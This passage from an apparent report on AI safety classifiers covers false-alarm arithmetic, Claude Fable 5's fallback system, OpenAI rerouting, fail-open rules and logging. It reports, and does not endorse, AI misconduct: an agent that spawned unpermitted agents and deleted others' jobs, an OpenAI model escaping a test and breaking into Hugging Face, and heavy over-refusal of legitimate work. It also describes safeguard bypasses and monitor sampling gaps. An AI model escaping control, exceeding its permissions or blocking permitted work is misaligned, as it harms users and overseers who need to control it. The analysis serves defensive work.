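However, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If the true rate were 0.055% instead of 0.05%, the same number of flags would give an estimate of 47 harmful responses rather than 100. At 0.06%, the formula gives about minus 5, which is impossible and means that at least one of the inputs is wrong. An error in recall changes the estimate much less. A recall of 80% would raise it only to 119. When harm is this rare, it is safer to review the flags and divide the number of correct ones by the recall. In the example, that gives 95/0.95, again 100, and doesn't require knowing the false-positive rate.

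### False alarms over a long task

False alarms accumulate over the calls in a long task, as they do over the tokens in a long response. An AI agent that fixes a bug may call the model hundreds of times to read files, edit code and run tests. If each call has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one in 200 calls is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{200} \approx 18\%$$

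If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, a harmless task of 200 calls has an 18% chance of being blocked at least once. At 1% per call, the chance is 87%. One block can ruin the whole task, so users may judge the classifier by the 18% even if the provider reports 0.1%. Repeated checks also make harmful tasks easier to catch. A classifier with only a 30% chance of catching each harmful step has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten, again assuming independence.

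Real calls aren't independent. Someone who works on computer viruses may trigger a flag in nearly every session, while someone who writes wedding speeches never does. At the extreme, a false alarm rate of 0.1% could mean that one user in a thousand gets a false alarm on every call and nobody else gets any. The average over all calls is the same as if false alarms were spread evenly, but almost no user gets them at that rate.

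### Who gets the false alarms

Suppose that 5% of a service's million responses are in a dialect the classifier handles badly. Its false-positive rate is 0.5% on those responses and 0.026% on the rest. The overall rate is still 0.05%, so the published figure is unchanged, but half of the 500 false alarms fall on that 5% of responses. If harm is equally common in both groups, about one flag in four is correct for most users, compared with one in fifty for speakers of the dialect. A reviewer who judged the classifier by its flags on the majority would trust it far too much with these speakers. If the responses concerned job applicants, some applicants would bear more of the errors than others.

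Gaps like this can arise wherever the training data has few examples of a language, dialect or subject. A test in standard English won't reveal them, so a developer has to measure each group separately.

Missed harm is uneven too. The *ExpGuard* test set lets Choi and colleagues compare guard models on finance, medicine and law. These are the F1 scores for responses:

| | Finance | Medicine | Law |
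|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| MD-Judge | 84.2 | 70.9 | 87.6 |
| WildGuard | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
| ExpGuard | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

Medicine was the weakest field for nine of the twelve guard models in the comparison, including ExpGuard itself. WildGuard did about as well as any of them on general benchmarks, but a pharmacy that chose it for that reason would have got a much worse classifier than it expected. Four older moderation tools, including Detoxify and Perspective, scored below 3 on the whole test. They mainly detect abusive language, so they can miss a polite explanation of how to hide financial losses.

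These figures call for caution because experts checked only the 964 financial examples, although Choi and colleagues describe the whole test set as annotated by experts. The experts were co-authors with experience in banking. They agreed closely with three language models' labels, and the researchers took this as evidence that the medical and legal labels were also reliable. The scores for medicine therefore measure agreement with language models rather than with doctors.

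ExpGuard's lead also seems to come only partly from specialised training. When the team removed the finance, medicine and law examples from the training data, ExpGuard's F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on the specialised prompts, but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on responses. Most of its advantage on responses must have come from something else, perhaps its larger collection of general examples.

Choi and colleagues designed the test to find harm hidden by technical language, so it doesn't measure how often a classifier interrupts a doctor or a banker with an innocent question. The best-documented case of such interruptions comes from biology and computer security.

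### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use because of its skill at hacking and biology. Anthropic therefore added new classifiers to Fable 5, and when one of them flagged a request about security, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and they would sometimes flag harmless requests, but they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

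False alarms from Fable's classifiers were easy to find. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how, the day after the launch, asking the model what protein is caused the system to switch to Opus. Anthropic soon fixed that case. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, saying that Fable rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, reported that the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger a false alarm. When Anthropic agreed to make its hidden limits on AI-development requests visible, it warned in a statement to Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined those classifiers.

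Anthropic's figure of under 5% is the share of sessions that are flagged, correctly or not. The rate per request can be much lower. If a session consisted of 50 calls with independent chances of a flag, a rate of 0.1% per call would be enough to interrupt about 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called the 5% a false-positive rate and said their team had seen far more blocks than that in legitimate security work. This experience doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. The average could be under 5% even if the rate were close to zero for most users and very high for a few.

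*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the rate of fallback to Opus was 100%.

In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. For a while, false flags became more common, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

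The classifiers improved first on biology, where they had deliberately blocked almost all questions at launch. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, so that it described more of the allowed harmless uses in detail, and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable now usually answers questions about symptoms and lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to another model.

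Fable 5.1 came out in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer security interventions per session. Anthropic says the new model has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1's safeguards can still interfere with ordinary work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, safeguards intervened in some tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and the company scored those tasks as zero.

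These percentages describe changes in the number of interventions. An 85% cut in fallbacks is good for users if nearly all the old fallbacks were false alarms, which seems likely, since a question about protein could trigger one. But Anthropic hasn't published the false-positive rate before and after the change, or how much recall fell. It says only that it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

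The number of false positives also depends on what counts as one. Anthropic lists debugging, log analysis and incident response among the uses that the security classifiers aren't meant to block, so a block there is an error. Anthropic does mean to block penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its own systems, until it can better confirm who is asking. A tester with a signed contract would call such a block a false alarm, but Anthropic would say that the classifier worked as intended. Anthropic's count of false positives could therefore fall to zero while the classifiers still blocked plenty of harmless work.

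### Why a provider might accept more false alarms

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", and it doesn't claim that most of what it blocks is dangerous. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the effect of small failures in the classifier, because a user who gets slightly past it usually reaches only the harmless requests at the edge. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case.

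The cost formula supports this reasoning if a miss is bad enough. If helping someone build a biological weapon were 10,000 times as bad as interrupting a student, the service should block at any probability above about 0.01%. Even the worst classifier in the first table, whose flags are wrong more than 99 times in 100, is right far more often than that, so the service should block whenever it flags a response.

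A wider margin should be judged by the additional flags it produces, not by the average flag. Suppose it raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. In a million responses, it catches 4 more harmful ones and adds 9,499 false alarms. The wider margin is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 2,400 times as bad as a false alarm, which seems plausible for a biological weapon but not for a rude joke.

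Fallback strengthens the provider's case by making each false alarm less harmful, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Anthropic adds that the realistic alternative was to delay Fable 5 by weeks or months while it refined the biology classifier. It also argues that intent is hard to judge in biology. Researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with similar work might look much the same from a drug company or a poisoner.

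Security teams dispute both costs in the formula. In *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that false alarms do a lot of harm during an attack. His main example is from July, when an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model, and lost time. Bianco doesn't say whether a classifier or the model itself was responsible for the refusal, but the delay would have been the same.

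He also thinks that blocking achieves less than providers assume, because attackers can use open models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's review of the Amazon report partly supports him, since it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. If the same help is available elsewhere, a miss does little additional harm, so $C_{FN}$ is small and the threshold for blocking should be high. Anthropic accepts this in principle and doesn't aim to block searches for vulnerabilities that other models can find, although it still blocks a large share of these low-risk requests as part of the margin. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have, which the classifiers mainly exist to protect.

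Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. Anthropic's longer-term answer is to give verified defenders and biologists access with fewer restrictions. Verification changes the probability that a request is harmful before the classifier checks anything. If a verified user's requests are one-tenth as likely to be harmful as the average request, the flag that was correct 16% of the time is correct only about 2% of the time, and blocking becomes harder to justify. A thief who took over a verified account would benefit from the same assumption.

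## What should happen to a flagged response?

A flag that is too weak to justify a ban can still justify a cheap, reversible action. Short of acting against the user, a service has five main options:

| Action | What it prevents | What a false flag costs | Can the service undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing at the time | A reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | Yes, by deleting the record |
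| Show a help resource | Some harm, if the user takes up the offer | A moment's distraction | Yes, and the user can ignore it |
| Block | Any text the user hasn't seen yet | The answer | Partly, by releasing the text late |
| Fall back to another model | Help that only the first model could give | The difference between the two answers | Yes, by returning to the first model |
| Hold for a person | Everything until the person decides | A delay and a reviewer's time | Yes, by releasing the text |

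A system can log a flagged response without changing it. Microsoft calls this "annotate", as opposed to "annotate and block", and offers it for models but not for agents. The restriction makes sense because an agent may have deleted a file or sent an email long before anyone reads the log.

Showing help resources suits cases where the user is the person at risk. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier that triggers a banner when it detects signs of suicidal thoughts. From the banner, the user can chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find services in their country. The contacts come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist may see a banner she doesn't need. This does her almost no harm, so the threshold can be low, though people may stop noticing a banner that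 appears too often.

The banner doesn't stop the chatbot's answer, so the answer still has to be good. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports some regressions in this area, which the company largely fixed by changing the standing instructions Claude receives on claude.ai. A pharmacy that uses the model through the API would have to write its own instructions and build its own banner.

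Blocking prevents more than fallback does. In Anthropic's tests on cyberattack tasks, Fable 5 made no progress in a mode that blocked flagged responses. With fallback, according to the system card, it performs about as well as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. Fallback thus limits an attacker to what the older model can do. That is enough if only the newest model is dangerous, but it does little for the pharmacy, because almost any model can state a lethal dose of paracetamol.

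Blocking a response can also cause harm. A filter that blocks questions about whether vaccines cause autism also blocks the answer that they don't. A parent whose child has just swallowed a handful of tablets needs an emergency number, so a pharmacy should include one in the message that replaces a blocked answer.

Holding a response for a person to release or block rarely works in a chat. If a service raised 595 flags a day and each took three minutes to read, its reviewers would need about 30 hours for each day's flags, and most of the users would have left by then. Holding works better for agents, since people often leave them to work alone. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises deployers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to compare each proposed tool call with the agent's permissions, refuse unauthorised calls, and pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves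 them.

### Anthropic's fallback, step by step

Suppose an engineer asks a software company's coding assistant, built on Claude Fable 5, how a piece of malware works. The classifier stops the request, and the API returns what Anthropic calls a refusal, with the category "cyber". Some refusals fit no named category, so the API returns them without one.

In Anthropic's own apps, the request would now go automatically to the latest Opus model, and the app would tell the engineer which model had answered. Through the API, nothing more happens unless the company has switched fallback on. The company can list up to three models for the API to try in order, or leave the choice to Anthropic, which recommends a model according to the category. A company might prefer its own list if it has already tested a particular model for its product.

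Some categories have no recommended model, so the refusal stands. One such category covers attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. A harmless prompt can trigger it, for example if a template includes a "reasoning" field for the model to fill in. Anthropic advises changing the prompt in such cases.

If the classifier acts before Fable has written anything, Opus answers from the beginning and the engineer waits a little longer. A block partway through is more complicated, because the outcome depends on whether the response is streamed. If it is, the text already on the screen stays there, a marker in the data shows where Fable stopped, and Opus continues from that point. If the company asked for the whole response at once, the API leaves out Fable's fragment and Opus starts over without it. Starting over seems safer, because continuing gives Opus the opening of an answer that a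 classifier has just stopped. If Opus also declines, the request goes to the next model on the company's list. If every model declines, the engineer receives the last refusal.

For about an hour afterwards, the API sends new turns in the conversation straight to the model that answered. This saves the company from paying for attempts that the classifier would probably stop again. Anthropic recognises the conversation by storing a hash (a code calculated from the text), not the messages themselves. But after a false flag on one question about malware, the engineer may spend the rest of the hour fixing an unrelated bug with the weaker model.

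Those later answers carry no marker, because no model declined the request. The data still includes the name of the model that wrote each one, but the engineer sees it only if the company displays it. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so Fable may answer again at any time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code recorded fallbacks in a separate log event, so even people testing Fable had to search the logs for answers that Opus had written.

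Finally, the API skips the fallback if Opus is overloaded or the company has reached its limit for that model. It then returns the original refusal, along with the name of a model that the company's software could try directly. Anthropic tells deployers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect. But a company under attack would suddenly send far more security questions than it had planned for, and could lose its fallback when it most needed one.

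Deployers can also leave gaps in fallback coverage. Fallback doesn't carry over to calls that an agent makes from inside a tool. It also isn't available for large batches of requests, so the company has to collect the refused items and resend them. These gaps matter less for models that trigger fewer flags. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, security requests fall back less often on Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) than on Fable 5.

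### Rerouting and waiting at OpenAI

OpenAI has handled flagged security requests in several ways. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes one used for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026. If classifiers detected suspicious activity, OpenAI automatically rerouted the user's requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The company applied these checks to accounts, so users who had lost the newer model could get it back by joining a programme that verified their identity. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

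When the rerouting began, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool notified users of a switch, and OpenAI expected other versions to follow within days. Until then, some people could receive a weaker model's answers without an on-screen warning, although the API's logs showed which model was used. ChatGPT users had complained of something similar in September 2025. DigitPatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* reports that they noticed OpenAI moving sensitive conversations to another model before it confirmed the practice.

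With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI holds the response while it runs an extra automated check. Codex displays a message that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. The response then either continues or is replaced by a notice that the content can't be shown. Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI promises that Codex won't silently switch models through this control.

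A false flag then delays the answer, but the user still gets it from the better model. Many engineers would prefer that to Anthropic's immediate but weaker answer. The advantage shrinks if an account has recently sent many requests that OpenAI's systems classified as risky, because the extra checks may then apply to everything the user asks, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

OpenAI has softened its wording as well. Some older versions of its apps display a message saying that the user's conversations have "multiple flags" for a possible cybersecurity risk, which reads like an accusation. The newer message mentions only extra checks, and OpenAI explains that a notice doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

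OpenAI says that companies using its specialised security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, through the API may get errors, sometimes partway through a streamed response, or temporarily lose access. It doesn't describe any rerouting for these models, so a company that wants a fallback has to build one.

### When the classifier is slow or down

A service also needs a rule for responses that the classifier never finished checking. Sending them anyway is called failing open, and withholding them is called failing closed.

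Microsoft's filter for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud fails open, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* advises deployers to check each response for the error message that marks it as unfiltered. A deployer that finds this message can withhold the response, so that its own service fails closed, unless it has already streamed the text to the user.

Deployers can also handle errors in the prompt check and the response check differently. WSO2 makes software that sits between an application and its models and lets deployers configure the two separately. Letting a prompt through unchecked is less risky if the response check still works.

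Whether it is reckless to fail open (send responses unchecked when the classifier is unavailable) depends on how rare harmful responses are. In the last section's example, 100 of a million responses are harmful. If the classifier is unavailable for 0.1% of the million, failing open sends 1,000 unchecked responses, which contain 0.1 harmful responses on average. Failing closed (withholding them all) would block nearly 1,000 harmless responses, about twice as many as the 500 false alarms the classifier raises when it works. At this rate of harm, failing closed is worthwhile only if a harmful response is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a missing one.

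This calculation assumes that outages are random, which they may not be. A filter with a time limit is more likely to fail on long responses, and detailed instructions tend to be long. People who want harmful answers may also notice an outage and exploit it. If 5% of the unchecked responses were harmful, failing closed would be worthwhile if a harmful answer was more than 19 times as bad as a missing one.

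The pharmacy could use both rules. An unchecked answer about opening hours can go out, but an unchecked answer about a dose should wait while the system retries the check or uses a simpler backup classifier. If neither works, the chatbot should tell the customer that it has a technical problem and give her the pharmacist's number, without implying that she asked for something forbidden. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI recommends failing closed when review is unavailable. A paused agent can resume later, but an attack on the wrong computer may be irreversible.

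### The answers Anthropic planned to weaken in secret

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it made fallback visible for security and biology but chose a hidden safeguard for requests about building frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic wouldn't tell the user. The possible methods were changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations ("steering"), and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

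Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it said in the system card that it was unsure how severe this risk is. It argued that a technical restriction would also be effective against developers willing to break its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic defended secrecy separately, on the grounds that people can probe a visible safeguard. They learn from each notice that an attempt failed, so they can keep changing the request until no notice appears. A visible classifier therefore has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests, release the model sooner and interrupt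 very few harmless users.

This is a serious argument, but it is based only on the number of false flags, and each one does much more harm when the user can't see it. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 requests, and each time the user needs a minute to notice the fallback and try something else. A hidden safeguard wrongly flags only 100, but each user spends four hours looking for the fault in code that the model deliberately made worse. The visible safeguard wastes about 17 hours and the hidden one 400. Users also can't report a false flag they don't know about, so the provider has less chance of correcting the classifier.

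Deliberately making some answers worse also harms users whose own answers are unaffected. Once they know about the practice, they may suspect sabotage in any poor answer on a related subject. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI describes a more practical worry, that academics could no longer trust their tests of the model because its answers may have been deliberately made worse.

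Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. A visible notice doesn't address that objection. Willison welcomed the later change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

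Secrecy probably worked least well against the developers it was aimed at. Anthropic had announced the safeguard in a public document, and a well-funded laboratory could run the same task on several models and compare the results. This comparison would have been much harder for a student with one subscription.

A provider can keep its detection methods private without misleading anyone about the answer. Anthropic's self-assessment is also hidden from users, but it doesn't change the response. With a fallback notice, users learn that a different model has answered, but not exactly what triggered the classifier. The notice still gives an attacker some feedback, but without it other users wouldn't know that the model had changed.

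The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. It revised the system card on 11 June.

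## What should be recorded about each check?

A fallback notice helps the user while she is reading the answer. If she complains a month later, or the provider wants to know whether its classifier was working that day, they have to rely on what the service recorded at the time. A log that holds only "success" or "error" won't help either of them much.

### Six outcomes

A record should distinguish at least these:

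- **Checked and clear.** The classifier finished and raised no flag.
- **Checked and flagged.** The classifier finished and raised a flag, whatever the service did next.
- **Not evaluated.** No classifier finished checking the text, perhaps because the filter was down, too slow, switched off, or set to check only a sample.
- **Stopped midway.** The response ended after the model had written part of it.
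- **Answered by another model.** The first model's answer didn't reach the user, or only part of it did, and a second model answered instead.
- **Technical failure.** A fault that had nothing to do with the content prevented an answer.

One request can involve several checks and more than one model. A classifier may stop Claude Fable 5 midway, Opus may then answer, and the pharmacy's own filter may time out on Opus's text, so the record needs an entry for each attempt. Anthropic's API returns data in this form, listing every model that ran, including those that declined, and how many tokens each used.

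If a log merges two outcomes, some question becomes impossible to answer:

| Merged outcomes | What nobody can tell afterwards |
|---|---|
| Clear, flagged | Whether the classifier objected |
| Clear, not evaluated | How much text went out unchecked |
| Clear, stopped midway | Whether the user got the whole answer |
| Clear, other model | Which model wrote the text that passed |
| Clear, technical failure | Whether the user got an answer at all |
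| Flagged, not evaluated | Whether the content looked harmful or the filter was down |
| Flagged, stopped midway | Whether the user had already read some of the text |
| Flagged, other model | Whether the user got an answer in the end |
| Flagged, technical failure | Whether trying again makes sense |
| Not evaluated, stopped midway | Whether the visible part had passed a check |
| Not evaluated, other model | Whether anything checked the second model's answer |
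| Not evaluated, technical failure | Whether unchecked text reached the user or no text did |
| Stopped midway, other model | Whether the text on the screen is a fragment |
| Stopped midway, technical failure | Whether the content caused the interruption |
| Other model, technical failure | Whether a classifier or a fault stopped the first model |

The second row is probably the most dangerous, because an outage then looks like good behaviour. Sampling has the same effect. Anthropic runs monitors that read its own staff's use of Claude after the fact. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document of that name, these monitors cover all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.2% of one kind in which the model uses tools. If an agent took ten harmful actions in that traffic and each was sampled independently, the monitor would have about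 a 2% chance of reading any of them. Readers can therefore infer very little from a log without flags unless it also records the sampling rate.

### Refusals that count as successes

A block by one of Claude's classifiers is even easier to overlook in a batch than in a single request, where it arrives with status code 200. Suppose the pharmacy sends Claude 2,000 medicine leaflets to summarise overnight, and a classifier blocks 40 of them. The results mark all 2,000 as "succeeded", though 40 have the stop reason "refusal", so a pharmacy that only counts successes will miss the blocks. If it tries to fix this with automatic fallback, which batches don't support, any request that includes it will come back as an error.

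Some blocks have no category, and Anthropic says this is permanent, so software should recognise a block by its stop reason rather than its category. The API usually sends a short explanation too, but Anthropic may change the wording at any time, so it is unsuitable for counting.

Even the model's name is easy to record incorrectly, because the first piece of data in a streamed response names the model that starts writing. If a classifier stops Fable after two paragraphs and Opus continues, that piece still names Fable. The deployer has to take the name from the marker at the handover or the list of attempts at the end.

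Anthropic advises deployers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the difference. If there are 100 refusals and another model answers 92 of those requests, eight requests went unanswered. But later turns that the API sends straight to the second model also carry a fallback entry, even though no model refused them. With 60 such turns, the log would contain 152 fallback answers for 100 refusals, and the totals would hide the eight unanswered requests. Deployers can correct for this by excluding turns whose list of attempts doesn't include the requested model.

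Agent frameworks add their own labels. Strands Agents, an open-source framework, has separate labels for several kinds of block. In its *StopReason*, "refusal" means that a streaming classifier intervened, "contentFiltered" that safety mechanisms filtered the content, and "guardrailIntervened" that a guardrail policy stopped the model. Cancelled runs and length limits also have their own labels. A model refusal in ordinary text would normally be labeled "endTurn", which marks a natural ending, so searching the log for "refusal" won't find it. No label marks a response that went out unchecked, because a stop reason records only why the text ended. The framework also accepts labels that aren't on its list, so a deployer needs a rule for those and shouldn't count them as successes by default.

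A gateway such as LiteLLM, which lets one application call models from many providers, has to translate all these labels. CodSpeed's *fix(responses): map refusal stop_reason to incomplete status in streaming* is a performance report on a change to LiteLLM that gives streamed refusals the status "incomplete". This is better than "completed", but an answer that reaches its length limit is also "incomplete", and the remedy there is to raise the limit. The deployer should store the provider's original label next to the translated one.

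### An example record

Suppose the pharmacy lets its chatbot repeat printed doses but not work them out from a child's weight. A mother asks how much medicine to give her son, and the pharmacy's own classifier flags the answer while the chatbot is still writing. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request | 5 October 2026, 14:02; request 81730, attempt 1 | To find the case again |
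| Classifier and version | Dose checker 3.2 | To rerun the same classifier |
| Policy and version | Medicines policy of 14 September | To apply the rule that was in force |
| Text checked | The prompt and the first 60 words of the response | To read what the classifier read |
| Score | 0.81 | To see how close the case was |
| Threshold | 0.70 | To see why the score led to a flag |
| Category | Dose worked out from weight | To know which objection to contest |
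| Outcome of the check | Flagged; response stopped midway | To separate it from a fault or a length limit |
| Action | Text withheld; pharmacist's number shown | To know what the customer saw |
| Serving model | Main model, September version; no fallback | To know whose answer it was |
| Reviewer | Duty pharmacist, 14:40 | To know who can explain the verdict |
| Final outcome | False flag: the packet has a table of doses by weight. Answer sent at 14:45 | To correct the case and measure precision |

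An engineer who has the classifier, the policy and the text can run the check again. If the score is 0.81 again, the classifier misjudged the answer. If it is 0.35, the text, the version or some other part of the system must have been different the first time. The record should include the exact text checked, because a streaming classifier scores only the part of the answer generated so far. A reviewer who reads the finished answer may find it obviously harmless, even though its first 60 words weren't when read on their own.

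It is easy to forget to record the threshold because it is the same for every response until someone changes it. If the pharmacy raised it to 0.85 in November, the mother's answer would pass, and an old flag at 0.81 would look like a malfunction to anyone who didn't know about the change. Scores for cleared responses are also worth keeping, because the pharmacy could use them to work out how many past answers a new threshold would have flagged.

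Some classifiers don't provide all of these fields. A reasoning model that reads a policy often gives no score and may give a different verdict on a second run, so the record should include its written reasoning. A hosted filter may change without notice, as AWS's does, and the old version may no longer be available. The pharmacy could keep a few dozen test texts and score them every week. A sudden shift in the scores would at least show that the filter had changed, and roughly when.

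When the provider's classifier blocks the response, the deployer knows less about the decision. Anthropic's API returns a category and an explanation, but no score, threshold or classifier version. The pharmacy can record that the block happened, but only Anthropic could reproduce it, so the request ID is worth keeping in case the pharmacy has to ask Anthropic about it.

The reviewer's verdict should go next to the classifier's rather than replace it. If the pharmacist changed "flagged" to "clear", the false alarm would no longer be counted. After a year of such corrections, the log would contain only correct flags, and the classifier's precision would appear to be 100%.

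### Benchmark scores "with fallback"

The serving model also matters to people who compare models. A benchmark score labelled "with fallback" describes two models working together.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. Classifiers block the first model on 40 of them, and it solves 128 of the other 160. The fallback model solves 20 of the blocked 40. The same run then has three possible scores:

| Treatment of the 40 blocked tasks | Score |
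|---|---|
| Count the fallback model's answers | 148 of 200, or 74% |
| Count them as failures | 128 of 200, or 64% |
| Leave them out | 128 of 160, or 80% |

The first score is the most useful to a customer who will use fallback. The second describes the service without fallback. The third looks most like a measure of the model's own ability, but the blocked tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. Without its classifiers, the first model could have scored anywhere from 64% to 84%.

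Anthropic used the second method for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0. On ProgramBench, where the rate of fallback to Opus was 100%, readers would learn little about Fable 5 from a score with fallback. Anyone who publishes such a score should also report how many tasks each model answered and how many it solved. The records already contain the number answered, if they name the serving model correctly.

### Eleven months without flags

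Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a failure in which the records were missing altogether. It happened on platforms where people hired through outside vendors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but that these classifiers protected none of the traffic on the platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

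The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of flags. Anthropic said that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The transcripts survived, but nobody could have found a suspicious one without searching the raw text.

Counting the flags might have exposed the problem. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's later system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags. The classifiers and users were different, so the number could have been very different too, but even a hundredth of it would be 665. Eleven months without a flag should have looked like a malfunction, particularly since some of the platform's users were paid to attempt harmful requests.

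After Anthropic learned of the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every turn that people had sent during those months for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

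That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like everyone else's in that group, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. If they found nothing concerning in a random 30, as many as about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. The review also depended on Sonnet 5's recall, since staff didn't read transcripts that it had cleared.

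Anthropic concluded more broadly that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". When it published its February risk report, the gap was still open, and it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has now changed that report's verdict from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, thezvi agrees that the chance of similar mistakes is the main worry, and is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how widely they spread. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would now think there was a good chance that they had avoided them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

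Another incident in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows that a missing log can leave an investigation unresolved. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents were monitored. The company discovered the agents only because of the damage.

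Blocking and logging should therefore have separate switches. A red team may need blocking turned off so that its work doesn't stop at the first flag, but a record of the flags is most useful in those same conversations. Each classifier should also report how many responses it checked, even when it flags none, so that an engineer can compare that count with the number of responses the model wrote and see whether any went unchecked.

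### How long to keep the records

The review was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, a review in April 2026 could have gone back no further than March.

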